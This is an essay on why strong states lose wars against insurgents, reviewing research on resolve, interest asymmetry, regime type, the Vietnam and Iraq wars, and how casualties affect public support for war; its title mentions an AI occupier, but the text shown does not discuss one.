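# Resolve, Casualties and Regime Type: Why Strong Powers Lose to Insurgents, and Whether an AI Occupier Would

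## What counts as losing to insurgents, and how often do strong states lose?

An insurgency is a violent, often long struggle by a non-state group against a political authority. The group may want independence, more autonomy or a different government, and it usually starts with fewer soldiers, less money and worse weapons than the state it fights. Such groups lost through most of the nineteenth century, but during the twentieth they began to lose far less often, even against the richest and best-armed countries. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) illustrates the change with Indochina. France held the territory for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, then failed to keep it after 1946 with an expeditionary force of nearly 200,000. Within another twenty years, an American force of 500,000 had also withdrawn from Vietnam.

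How common such defeats are depends a good deal on what one counts as an insurgency, and on what one counts as losing.

### Terms

Insurgents mostly fight as guerrillas. Small, mobile groups strike and withdraw, avoid open battle where they can, and try to win over at least part of the civilian population. After the British took Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders chose to carry on in this way rather than surrender. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, notes that the method needs a sanctuary, such as mountains, forest or a friendly border, and a population willing to provide information, supplies and recruits. But guerrillas cannot hold ground, so they leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach. They accept this because they aim to break the enemy's will to fight rather than his capacity to do so.

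Not every civil war is an insurgency in this sense. *Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) separates irregular civil wars from conventional ones. In an irregular war, such as the Taliban's war against the Afghan government and NATO, lightly armed rebels face a government's regular army. In a conventional war, such as the Libyan war of 2011, both sides have heavy weapons and a front line divides them. The irregular wars in the paper's data that had ended lasted 113 months on average, compared with 40 for the conventional ones.

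The counterinsurgent is the state or other power that fights the insurgents (many datasets call it the incumbent). The Philippine government was the counterinsurgent against the Huk rebels of 1946–51. An external occupier is a counterinsurgent that fights outside its own country, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Its home country is the metropole, which in the Algerian war of 1954–62 was mainland France. The distinction matters because an external occupier can go home, whereas the Philippine government was already in its own country.

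Resolve is the willingness to go on fighting despite the costs. It was strong among the Vietnamese revolutionaries, who had been at war for more than a quarter of a century when Mack wrote. Resolve differs from having a lot at stake, but the two tend to go together so closely that Arreguín-Toft uses the words interchangeably. Casualty sensitivity is how much support for a war falls as a country's own soldiers are killed or wounded. An electorate that backs an expedition at the start but wants it over after the first thousand deaths is highly casualty-sensitive.

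Regime type is the form of a state's government. Most of the statistical tests measure it with Polity, a dataset that scores states from −10 (highly autocratic) to +10 (highly democratic). Strong states that lost to insurgents include France, which was a democracy when it went to war in Algeria, and the Soviet Union, which was an autocracy when it went to war in Afghanistan.

### Winning the battles and losing the war

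In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) classify 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 by how each ended for the counterinsurgent. They count a win when the state defeats the insurgents militarily and destroys their organization, or when the war ends without any political concession to the insurgents. Wins include Britain's victory in the second Boer War and Argentina's defeat of the ERP, a left-wing guerrilla group, in 1973–77.

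A draw means the state had to grant some but not all of the insurgents' demands. For example, Colombia's M-19 gave up its armed struggle in exchange for taking part in politics as a party. In Djibouti, the Afar rebels demobilized and two of their leaders joined the cabinet.

A state loses when it concedes all or nearly all of the insurgents' demands, up to independence or the removal of the country's rulers. By this definition, the United States lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Britain in Aden (1963–67). A state can also lose at home, as the Chinese Nationalist government did against Mao's communists (1945–49).

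Lyall and Wilson left casualty ratios and the pace of rebel recruitment out of this scheme, partly because reliable figures are hard to get but mostly because guerrilla war depends much more on the population's allegiance than on success in battle. A state may win every engagement and still concede, either because the insurgents outlast it or because it fears another uprising and offers terms to an organization it has already beaten.

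Algeria is the standard case of a strong state winning militarily but losing the war. In the Battle of Algiers, French troops under General Massu broke up the network of the FLN, the independence movement, and by Mack's account the FLN never regained the military initiative. But France gave up the war within four years, after granting all of the rebels' original demands. Massu's men had used torture to win the battle, which helped create the opposition in France that led it to give up. Similarly, the Tet offensive of 1968 in Vietnam was a severe defeat for the communist forces by body count, but it led President Johnson not to run again. Afterwards, Washington turned down a military request for more troops for the first time, refusing to send about 200,000 men.

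Coding wars by their political result is the right choice for this question, since states go to war for political results. But this coding doesn't reflect the losses or methods involved. The Boer War counts as a plain British win, although as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British concentration camps, more than the combatant casualties of both sides combined, according to Arreguín-Toft. The coding also doesn't record why a state gave up. A government that withdraws because its public has had enough gets the same entry as one whose ministers decide the territory isn't worth the money, so explaining why states lose requires other evidence.

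### The record since 1800

Lyall and Wilson included a war only if the insurgents followed a guerrilla strategy and the fighting caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. Wars that shifted between guerrilla and conventional fighting, such as Vietnam, qualified if the guerrilla phase lasted longer. They excluded wars still unresolved at the start of 2006. They drew their cases from four existing datasets and, for the years before 1945, from military encyclopedias. Nearly half of the cases (135) appear in none of the four datasets.

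Great powers (Britain, France, Russia, the United States from 1898 and a handful of others) won nearly 81 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 percent after it. The win rate of all other states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. Win rates peaked between 1850 and 1875. The wars these states did not win include draws as well as defeats.

The fall in states' success against insurgents is large. Great powers did no better than minor states before the First World War, and only slightly better afterwards. Many of the minor states were also fighting on their own soil, as Colombia and Djibouti were. Loss of public interest in distant empires is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

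Lyall and Wilson argue that a colonial campaign of the 1840s can be compared with a war of the 1990s because guerrilla warfare depends on no particular technology. Some writers trace it back to the Scythian irregulars of the time of the Persian king Darius. This argument supports comparing the insurgents more than it supports comparing the states, because armies, news media and ideas of nationhood changed a great deal between 1800 and 2005. But those changes are the leading candidates for explaining the decline, and weighing them requires comparing the two periods.

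The nineteenth-century figures call for caution. Lyall and Wilson found 105 cases from before 1900 and say this is certainly an undercount, especially if states destroyed some insurgent groups, and the societies around them, so completely that little record survives. They think the missing cases would only sharpen the contrast between the centuries. That is true if the missing cases are wars of annihilation that the state won. For example, adding 20 such wars to a list of 100 wars with 80 state wins would raise the win rate from 80 to 83 percent.

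A second count, with different inclusion criteria, shows the same decline. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) covers wars in which one side had at least ten times the material power of the other. He measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's total because great powers have commitments elsewhere, which lowers the effective threshold to five to one. A state therefore counts as strong only relative to its opponent. Italy in 1935 was strong compared with Ethiopia but weak compared with the Soviet Union. In 200 such wars from 1800 to 2003, the strong side won 71.5 percent and the weak side 28.5 percent. The strong side's share was 88.2 percent in 1800–49, 79.5 in 1850–99, 65.1 in 1900–49 and 48.8 in 1950–99. Dividing the years into five- or ten-year periods gives the same overall trend.

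Strong states' overall win rate of 71.5 percent is higher than the recent win rates in the insurgency data, partly because it averages over two centuries and more than half of the wars date from the first. The samples also differ in other ways. Arreguín-Toft requires 1,000 battle deaths a year, a stricter threshold than 1,000 in total, and he includes conventional wars and urban revolts along with guerrilla wars. Lyall and Wilson set no power threshold. They call the ten-to-one ratio arbitrary and warn that it may bias the selection, and they object to mixing types of war whose outcomes may have different causes.

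Data from Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that the objection to mixing conventional and irregular wars is sound, since governments lost about 40 percent of conventional civil wars but only 11 percent of irregular ones. Still, both lists show a downward trend despite their very different rules, so the trend is hard to attribute to either list's definition of a case. The lists are not fully independent, because both draw on the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic database of wars.

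The size of the fall in the win rate is much less certain. Balcells and Kalyvas used the same three outcomes, adjusted some of the individual codings, and applied them to civil wars from 1944 to 2004. Governments won 66 percent of the irregular wars, rebels won 11 percent, and 22 percent ended in draws. For nearly the same years, 1945 to 2005, Lyall and Wilson's figures for 135 insurgencies add up to 45 state victories, or one in three. The first rate is twice the second, although both teams defined winning in much the same way. Most of the difference presumably comes from which wars each team included.

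Neither figure deserves much weight by itself. Balcells and Kalyvas concede that their results on outcomes hold up less well across datasets than their results on how long wars last and how violent they are. They also argue that guerrillas seem more successful than they are because of a few famous victories, in China, Cuba and Vietnam, and because states almost always won in an earlier age. Other scholars agree that states did worse against insurgents in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, even if complete victory for the insurgents may have stayed fairly rare.

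An explanation must therefore account for both why strong states lose to weak opponents at all and, as Arreguín-Toft points out, why they do so more often than they once did. The proposed explanations fall into three groups. The first concerns what is at stake. Mack's classic argument is that insurgents are fighting for survival while an external power is fighting for something less. The second concerns regime type, on the theory that democracies tire of casualties and brutal methods sooner than autocracies do, which Lyall (2010) tested in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* The third concerns how the two sides fight. Arreguín-Toft thinks the match between their strategies is decisive, while Lyall and Wilson point to the reliance on vehicles and machines, which they think cuts modern armies off from the people around them.

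## Why would a stronger power give up a war it cannot lose militarily?

The Algerian rebels could not invade France, and the Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States. Even if they had destroyed every unit sent against them, both countries could have raised and sent more troops. Mack reasons that insurgents who cannot defeat an occupying power militarily can win only if something political stops it from using its strength. He calls this process political attrition, the wearing down of a power's political ability to wage war while its army stays unbeaten.

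### The argument from unequal stakes

The insurgents face a foreign army in their own country, while the occupier's population at home faces no comparable threat, so the war is total for the insurgents and limited for the occupier. This difference in stakes, called the interest asymmetry, affects how well each side holds together. Occupation gives rival local groups a common enemy, and Mack thinks repression sometimes created national unity where none had existed. He notes an exception in Malaya, where a deep divide separated the Chinese insurgents from the Malays.

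A government fighting a limited war also has to weigh it against its other goals. When Britain faced Nazi Germany, its parties suspended elections and formed a coalition, and military spending took priority over other goals. The US government never gave Vietnam that priority. At the peak of the ground war, about a quarter of one percent of the US population was serving there. The country had the people and the money to send far more troops, but a bigger war meant higher taxes, more conscription and less money for public welfare.

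None of this matters much if the occupier wins quickly, as it usually expects to. Mack points out that the small colonial wars of the nineteenth century met little opposition at home. His exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, were both long and bitter.

So the insurgents have to survive and keep imposing costs. Mack separates direct costs, meaning soldiers killed and equipment destroyed, from the indirect costs that follow in the stronger power's politics and morale at home. He thinks direct costs matter strategically only when they lead to indirect ones. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese destroyed a force of only 3 percent of the French troops in Indochina, and the United States was already paying for most of the war. But the French government could no longer get the political support to send more men.

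Losses like these divide the home country, because people who would accept them in a war for survival start asking what they are for. Soldiers start asking too, and Mack cites the mutinies, desertions and murders of officers in the last years of the American war in Vietnam, which he contrasts with how well American soldiers fought in the Second World War. He also notes that the firebombing of Dresden caused no great moral outcry in Britain, while napalm and defoliants in Vietnam caused a great deal of protest in America. He attributes the difference to what people thought was at stake. That is plausible, although the two cases are more than twenty years apart and differ in other ways, including how much of the bombing the public saw.

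The division then becomes a problem in its own right, because arguments about the war take up time and political support that the government wants for its other plans. Its leaders need not believe the war is wrong, and Mack denies that they usually do. The balance between the factions shifts until the government has no choice but to concede.

Military remedies tend to make this worse. If the occupier spreads its troops out to control territory, small garrisons become easy targets. If it concentrates them, it leaves other areas unguarded. It can escape this dilemma by sending many more troops, but that increases the burden at home. Bringing troops back to calm the public weakens the army in the field. Insurgents therefore have reason to provoke an escalation, even though it appears to hurt them.

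Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, had already treated the willingness to bear losses as a critical factor in war, alongside strength. He studied 40 international wars and found that when the weaker side was more willing to suffer, the stronger side was still favored, but only by about 60 to 40. Mack added an explanation of why one side is more willing to suffer than the other.

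His evidence for the later steps has a gap. He observes that the war was deeply divisive at home in every case where the insurgents won, but to show that division causes withdrawal, he would also have to examine wars that the occupier won. The Boer War, for example, divided Britain, but Britain fought on and won.

### Vietnam and the Tet offensive

American planners in 1965 assumed that the Vietnamese communists would give up, at least for a time, if they suffered enough. *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller 1980) argues that this was a reasonable mistake. The United States was trying only to keep the North Vietnamese government from taking the south, not to overthrow it, so the North Vietnamese could have retreated and tried again later. Guerrillas had faded away in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya, and the communist side in Korea had settled for the prewar border.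 At the end of 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the United States a fifty-fifty chance of success by early 1967.

The punishment was severe. The official American count of communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, which is probably much too high. In a 1974 survey of generals who had held command in Vietnam, 61 percent of respondents said the body count was often inflated. Mueller estimates the true number at 500,000 to 600,000, partly because the North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, agreed in 1969 that he had lost half a million men, when the war still had six years to run.

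Mueller compares this toll with a population of about 20 million, counting North Vietnam plus an allowance for its supporters in the south, and gets a loss of 2.5 to 3 percent. The allowance is a guess, but even counting everyone in both halves of Vietnam would give 1.7 to 2 percent. Japan had lost 1.4 percent of its population in battle when it surrendered in 1945. Hardly any country in the 100 international wars since 1816 had lost more than 2 percent, and most of those that did were fighting for their existence in the world wars.

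The United States lost about 46,500 men in battle over the same years, or roughly 0.02 percent of its population. By Mueller's figures, the communists' losses relative to population were more than a hundred times those of the Americans, but the Americans left first. Ho Chi Minh, whom Rosen quotes, had predicted that the Americans would kill ten Vietnamese for every soldier they lost, but that "it is they who will tire first."

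The Tet offensive of 1968 was the turning point. The communists attacked all over South Vietnam, hoping to set off a general uprising and bring down the government in Saigon. They failed at both and lost about 30,000 men. The Viet Cong, the southern communist guerrillas, suffered so badly that regular North Vietnamese units had to take over almost all the large-scale fighting. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Mueller's article when it appeared, thinks it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States and Saigon won the guerrilla war in the four years that followed.

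But Washington stopped escalating. It authorized no further troop increases after March 1968. It cut back the bombing of North Vietnam, stopped it later that year, and began handing the ground war over to the South Vietnamese. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), who model American opinion during the war, treat Tet as a shock that marked a turning point.

A military success could have this effect because American strategy depended on the enemy giving up. After nearly three years of bombing and ground combat, the communists had still been able to attack the whole country at once, and American intelligence now estimated that they could replace their losses by lying low and drawing out the war. Henry Kissinger made the general point in 1969, in a line Mack quotes: "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

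Vietnam fits Mack's argument less well after that. The peace accord was not signed until January 1973, almost five years after Tet, and the war ended in 1975, when a conventional North Vietnamese offensive took Saigon. Congress had cut American aid the year before, and the South Vietnamese army was running short of ammunition and spare parts. Political attrition explains the American withdrawal and the cut in aid, but the South Vietnamese government was then defeated militarily while fighting in its own country.

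Mueller adds that Americans lost interest partly because South Vietnam became less valuable to the United States during the war. The United States was in Vietnam mainly to stop communism from sweeping Southeast Asia. A communist debacle in Indonesia and China's turn inward during the Cultural Revolution, neither of which involved the insurgents, reduced that threat.

### A rule for staying or leaving

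Mack gives no formula, but a simple rule helps in checking his logic. A side fights for another year if

h × V > c

where h is the chance that the opponent gives way during that year, V is the value of winning rather than leaving, and c is the cost of another year of war.

Suppose h is 0.05 for both sides. The occupier values winning at 10 and loses 1 in each year of war, while the insurgents value winning at 100 and lose 4. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has estimated them. For the occupier, h times the value of winning is 0.5, which is less than its yearly loss of 1, so it leaves. For the insurgents, the same calculation gives 5, which is more than their yearly loss of 4, so they stay even though they lose four times as much each year as the occupier.

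The answer is the same over a longer period. If the opponent has a 5 percent chance of giving way each year, it takes 20 years on average to do so. An occupier that waited would expect losses of 20 to gain something worth 10, while the insurgents would expect losses of 80 to gain something worth 100.

The rule also shows why a government might start a war that it later abandons. This occupier stays as long as h, its yearly chance of winning, is above 10 percent. McNamara's estimate for Vietnam implies a yearly chance of a little under one half, which makes even a modest prize worth fighting for. The insurgents need only a 4 percent yearly chance to keep fighting.

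An occupier can therefore switch from staying to leaving because h falls, c rises or V falls. Tet plausibly lowered h. If an occupier put the chance of victory at 0.15 before such an attack and at 0.05 afterwards, it would go from staying (1.5 against 1) to leaving (0.5 against 1), even if it lost few men and the attackers lost thousands. The divisions that Mack describes raise c. Mueller argues that developments in Indonesia and China lowered V. All three changes happened at about the same time in Vietnam, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

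Real decisions are more complicated than this rule. It leaves out past losses, for example, although governments often cite them as a reason to continue. The two sides' chances also depend on each other. If the insurgents can see that the occupier is close to leaving, their own h rises and even terrible losses become worth bearing. Mueller accepts that the American peace movement must have encouraged Hanoi in this way, but he thinks the North Vietnamese would have fought on without it. Betts observes that each side's tolerance for pain varied with how close it thought it was to success.

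The rule predicts when a side will stop fighting, but a side that keeps fighting won't necessarily win. If an occupier's yearly cost is only 0.1 and winning is still worth 10, it will stay as long as it sees more than a 1 percent chance of success. The insurgents may conclude that it will never leave, in which case their own h falls towards zero and they have reason to give up. But they can also reduce their costs, as the North Vietnamese did after Tet by avoiding large battles and waiting. If the insurgents cut their yearly cost from 4 to 0.5, a chance of one in 200 is enough to keep them fighting, and the war can continue for decades without a winner.

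South Vietnam's government lost even though, in Betts's judgment, its stakes in the war were comparable to Hanoi's. It had no other country to withdraw to, and it was still fighting when its army collapsed in the spring of 1975.

### Settlers, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

Mack makes an exception for settlers from the metropole. They stand to lose their political power and much of their property if the insurgents win, so they do what they can to prevent a withdrawal. If the metropole looks likely to leave anyway, they may try to break away and govern the territory themselves, as the white Rhodesians did and the French settlers in Algeria tried to do.

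Once settlers govern alone, the interest asymmetry is gone, because they have nowhere to withdraw to and both sides are fighting for survival. Mack expected settlers to be in many ways a harder enemy than the much more powerful metropole, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. In the rule, their V is closer to 100 than to 10. Still, white rule in Rhodesia ended in 1980, so a large stake did not guarantee the result there either.

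The Soviet Union clearly had a large interest in Hungary and Czechoslovakia when it intervened there in 1956 and 1968, although Mack's reasoning implies that its interest was limited because neither country could threaten it with invasion. Czechoslovak factories processed Soviet and East European raw materials, and the country was a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. The Soviet Union had been invaded from the west twice within living memory. Above all, its leaders feared that demands for national independence would spread to the other satellite states and then to the Soviet Union itself. Mack therefore allows that an external power may have strong interests even when its survival is not at stake, and that the stronger those interests are, the more it will resist withdrawal.

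These two cases cannot show how much the Soviet interest mattered, because either of two other facts could also explain why the Soviet Union stayed. The resistance collapsed quickly, so the costs never had time to accumulate, and the Soviet Union was an autocracy that did not tolerate public opposition.

Mack argues that the pressure to leave comes from the structure of the conflict, while the political system affects what form the pressure takes and how strong it gets. Every government has to divide limited resources among competing goals, and in a closed system the dispute mostly takes place inside the ruling elite, as it did in Portugal over its African wars. If he is right, an occupier without voters would still have people arguing that the war takes too many resources. In 1975 he had little evidence for this beyond Portugal. Some writers at the time cited particular cases as proof that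 closed societies win these wars and open ones lose them. Mack concedes that open societies seem more vulnerable. He notes that the American bombing of Laos displaced more civilians than the bombing of Vietnam but caused much less controversy, because the authorities kept reporters out.

Pressure can also come from abroad. The Dutch agreed to a settlement with the Indonesian nationalists when the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands. Mack calls this threat the critical factor in that war, which doesn't fit with his conclusion that internal dissent was behind every forced withdrawal, since Indonesia is on his own list of insurgent successes. In *Great Powers, Small Wars*, Deriglazova (2014) studies British decolonization and the American war in Iraq, and gives weight to economics and international factors as well as domestic politics, and less to military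 capacity and strategy.

### Did the loser really care less?

If the only evidence that the United States had less resolve than North Vietnam is that it left first, then resolve cannot explain why it left. The objection applies well beyond Vietnam. Kertzer (2019) calls resolve "our favorite explanatory variable" in *Resolve in international politics*, a talk based on his 2016 book of the same name, and lists 15 lines of research that rely on it, including Mack's and Rosen's.

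The debate over Mueller's article shows how easily explanations based on resolve become circular. Mueller had written that unifying Vietnam was far from central to North Vietnam's survival, which made its losses hard to understand. Betts and Frederick Brown, a State Department official, both replied that unification was close to an absolute goal for Hanoi. Mueller answered that the losses the communists had been willing to accept certainly suggested its importance to them. This is better than inferring resolve from the war's outcome, because the losses came first. But it still infers the stakes from the behavior they are supposed to explain.

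There is some better evidence for North Vietnam. Konrad Kellen studied communist morale for the RAND Corporation, using long interviews with North Vietnamese and Viet Cong prisoners. By Mueller's account, he found that nearly all of them believed in their cause and in final victory, even though their leaders kept telling them the war would be long. In 1972, three years before the war ended, Kellen wrote that he could not see how such morale could be broken. Prisoners aren't a random sample of an army, but soldiers who let themselves be captured are unlikely to be the most determined.

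Mack avoids circular reasoning in another way, by using conditions that anyone can check before a war starts: whether the insurgents could invade the metropole and whether the occupier has a home to return to. But external occupiers are nearly always safe from invasion and able to go home, whether they win or lose, so these conditions can't explain why Britain won in South Africa and lost in Aden. Arreguín-Toft attributes such differences to strategy.

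A constant also cannot explain why strong states have won less often since the nineteenth century. Mack argues that colonized peoples used to fight European armies in open battle and lost quickly. That may be true of many colonial wars, but Lyall and Wilson's list contains only guerrilla wars, and great powers won most of those fought before the First World War. Something else must have changed, such as the occupiers' losses or how much they valued the territory.

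To explain why some occupiers stay and others leave, Mack has to appeal to the strength of their interests, which he admits are vague and hard to measure. He also says that the potential for division at home exists whatever the interests at stake. Together, these claims can fit almost any outcome, because one can say that an occupier that left had too little at stake and that one that stayed had more than it seemed. Mack acknowledged this and presented his argument as a framework for studying such wars rather than a model to test.

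Mack made two forecasts, which test his argument more fairly than explanations of wars that were already over. In 1974 he wrote that the only open questions were when and how Portugal would withdraw from Africa and Britain from Northern Ireland. Portugal left its African colonies soon afterwards, but Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. Britain may have stayed because it had more at stake there than in a distant colony, or because the Protestant majority played the same role as colonial settlers, but Mack knew about both factors when he made the forecast.

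Kertzer's research is the most direct attempt to measure resolve separately from results. He argues that resolve depends on both the situation, including the stakes, and the traits of the people making the decision. He first ran a laboratory experiment and a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, varying the circumstances of a military intervention and measuring participants' personal traits outside politics. He then studied great powers' military interventions from 1946 to 2003, measuring the situations and traits separately and estimating their combined effect with a statistical method designed for causes that work together.

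He found that resolve affected what states did even when he measured it independently of the outcome. This answers the strongest version of the circularity objection, which is that resolve is just another name for winning.

But the finding only partly supports Mack. Kertzer also found that traits were especially important, and that they were the same ones psychologists use to explain willpower in general. Two governments with the same stakes and losses may then behave differently because different people are in charge, whereas Mack expects the structure of the conflict to put similar pressures on both. *Resolve, reputation, and foreign policy*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, describes a growing focus in later research on domestic politics, leaders and individual psychology.

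Kertzer's study of interventions also concerns the great powers. Mack's argument is about the gap between two sides, so a proper test would need a comparable measure for the insurgents across many wars. RAND has since developed a framework for analyzing national will to fight, but describes its model as exploratory. For most insurgencies, researchers still infer how much the rebels were willing to endure mainly from the hardship and losses they suffered.

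## Do casualties turn a public against a war, and does that end it?

Resolve is easier to measure among the American public, because pollsters have surveyed Americans during every large war since the 1940s. Casualties can push an occupier out only if deaths turn the public against the war and that opposition makes the government withdraw. The evidence that deaths reduce support is much stronger than the evidence that lost support brings troops home.

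### From deaths to opinion

Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, compared polls from the two wars and found nearly the same pattern in both. Support started high and then fell with the logarithm of total American casualties, a count that includes the wounded. His 1973 book, *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, puts the drop at about 15 percentage points for every tenfold rise in casualties. One of his equations for Korea, which uses only polls with nearly the same questions as the Vietnam ones, is

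support = 117.44 − 15.51 × log₁₀(casualties)

At 1,000 casualties the logarithm is 3, so predicted support is 117.44 − 46.53, or about 71 percent. At 10,000 casualties it is about 55 percent, and at 100,000 about 40 percent. The same number of additional casualties therefore reduces support less as the war goes on. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers support by 4.7 points, but an increase from 100,000 to 101,000 lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. In a later passage that Econlib quotes, Mueller explains that a war loses its reluctant supporters early, leaving the more committed ones.

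However, total casualties and the length of a war can both only increase. If an army loses the same number of soldiers every month, the logarithm of its total casualties is the logarithm of the number of months plus a constant, so the equation would fit equally well with time in place of deaths. Miller (2007) makes this point less formally in a hostile blog post, *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, arguing that other things that build up during a long war could produce the same decline.

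American support for the Korean War also moved in ways that the casualty count can't explain. An opinion article at History News Network puts support at 66 percent in August 1950, when about 5,000 Americans had died, and 39 percent that December, after China had entered the war and repeatedly defeated American forces. By Mueller's equation, a 27-point drop requires casualties to multiply by about 55, which would mean about 275,000 deaths, several times the American toll for the whole war. Support then rose when American forces went back on the offensive, even as deaths passed 20,000. Mueller attributes the early drop to the heavy losses of the opening phase and thinks particular events made little difference to the trends, but the defeats seem to explain this drop better.

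In *War, Casualties, and Public Opinion* (1998), political scientists Scott Gartner and Gary Segura argued that a running total of casualties hides the effect of recent losses. They found that in Korea and Vietnam, recent casualties predicted opinion better while losses were accelerating, and the running total did better once losses were slowing. Their earlier study with Michael Wilkening found that Californians' views of the president's Vietnam policy were related to the number of dead from their own county, especially early in the war. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2024) object in *Losing on the Home Front?* that this study covers a single state and doesn't separate the effect of the deaths from other differences between counties.

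Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who hears about which losses. Gartner (2008), in *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*, ran six with almost 3,000 participants, three about Iraq and three about hypothetical interventions. Approval fell both when recent casualties were higher and when casualties were rising. A month with 100 deaths should therefore reduce approval more after a month with 50 than after a month with 200.

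Polls from the Iraq war do not fit so well. *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* (2012), which used more than 400 polls from the war's first six years, found that the running total of casualties explained the decline in support better than recent losses did, both when the fighting was escalating and when it was dying down. News coverage may be part of the reason. In *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006), an exchange with Gelpi and Reifler, Louis Klarevas notes that American news reports nearly always gave the total since the invasion. People may react to whichever figure they are given, whether that is recent losses in an experiment or the total on the news.

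The best evidence that combat deaths change opinion comes from Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front*, by Fetzer and colleagues, used surveys from nine countries that had troops there between 2007 and 2011, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Poland. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, reports a sample of 26,776 respondents. Interviews for each survey were spread over time, so some people answered shortly before their country lost soldiers and others shortly after, largely by chance. The length of the war is therefore much less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

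Deaths from insurgent attacks raised the demand for withdrawal. Deaths among allied troops had a weaker effect. Accidental deaths had no detectable effect, so the loss of life can't be the whole explanation. Fetzer and colleagues think people also treat combat deaths as a sign that the war is going badly. But newspapers covered accidents less, and that alone could explain why accidental deaths and combat deaths had different effects.

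News coverage matters. When a major sports match pushed the war out of the newspapers, combat deaths no longer raised the demand for withdrawal. In a separate American experiment in 2020, telling people about their own country's battlefield deaths sharply increased the share who wanted to leave. But Fetzer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Tanisha Fazal, about a hypothetical deployment to Syria, in which the number of casualties made no difference. The survey results cover reactions soon after an event, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

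### Expected success, stakes and party leaders

If combat deaths matter partly as a sign of how the war is going, a public that expects to win should tolerate more of them. Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) make this argument about Iraq in *Success Matters*. They followed President Bush's approval rating from March 2003 to October 2004 and found that American deaths did not lower it during the invasion, lowered it steadily during the occupation, and stopped lowering it for a time after the United States handed sovereignty back to an Iraqi government in mid-2004. In the same team's surveys, people's tolerance for further deaths depended on whether they thought the war was right and, above all, whether they thought it would succeed. Sidman and Norpoth found that the prospect of victory had also mattered in Korea and Vietnam.

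Klarevas doubts that expecting to win sustains public support for a war. In June 2006, polls found that 54 or 55 percent of Americans still expected success in Iraq, yet about 60 percent disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. He asks how a majority could expect success and still oppose the war.

Gelpi and Reifler reply that their claim is about changes rather than levels. Between October 2004 and June 2006, optimism fell by about ten points and disapproval rose by about ten, while American deaths grew by a factor of two and a half. Mueller's rule of thumb predicts a drop of about six points from that increase, so the casualty explanation does reasonably well here too. Gelpi and Reifler accept that a few polls can't settle the matter.

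The two sides also disagree about how many deaths the public will accept. In a survey from the late 1990s, Feaver and Gelpi asked Americans how many military deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000, which they cited in a newspaper article as evidence of a tolerant public. Klarevas points out that the median answer was 500 and the most common was 100. A few people naming huge numbers had raised the average. The median is a better guide to when a majority will turn against a war, although answers about a hypothetical war are poor predictors of how people will react to a real one.

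A deeper problem with expected success is that people who support a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, may say it will succeed because they support it. The political scientists Adam Berinsky and James Druckman raised this objection in 2007. In *Assuming the Costs of War*, published the same year, Berinsky argued that most people know little about events on the battlefield and take their view of a war from politicians they trust. The public mostly supports a war when leaders of both parties do, but if the leaders split, voters divide along party lines whatever the death toll.

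He tested this during the Iraq war by telling randomly chosen survey respondents how many American soldiers had died. Many people had the number wrong, but learning the correct one made no detectable difference to their support. He also found that support for the Second World War held up as American losses climbed into the hundreds of thousands. Mueller had noticed something similar in passing. Support for the Vietnam war hit a new low in August 1968, just after the Republican convention had criticized the war on television, and he wondered whether the criticism had swayed conservatives whom the protesters had never reached. He conceded that support might have fallen that far anyway.

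Berinsky's experiment conflicts with Gartner's and with the one Fetzer and colleagues ran, but the participants were given different information. Berinsky gave people a casualty total to replace their own rough guess, after more than a year of war news. Gartner gave them trends, which are harder to pick up from the news. The sports matches don't show whether casualties or politicians change opinion, because a match that crowds out reports of deaths presumably crowds out criticism of the war as well. Politicians also probably turn against a war partly because soldiers are dying in it, in which case deaths affect opinion through them.

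The same losses reduce public support far more in some wars than in others. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iraq war support fell so fast*, a majority of Americans first called the Vietnam war a mistake in August 1968, after more than 25,000 Americans had died there, and the Iraq war a mistake in June 2004, after around 800 had died. Mueller attributes the difference to weaker commitment to the cause in Iraq, as Americans had come to discount the claims about weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. In early 1944, by contrast, only 14 percent of Americans thought they would come to see entering the Second World War as a mistake.

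In these comparisons, the number of deaths the public will accept depends on what people think the war is for, which is a version of the interest asymmetry. Klarevas agrees with Gelpi's team on this, but they disagree about how much the prospect of winning adds to the public's tolerance for casualties.

### From opinion to withdrawal

Governments have often fought on for years after losing their public. The United States signed the Vietnam peace accord in January 1973, more than four years after a majority of Americans first called the war a mistake. More than 20,000 Americans died in Vietnam after the end of 1968. A majority first called the Iraq war a mistake in June 2004, and the last troops left seven and a half years later, in December 2011.

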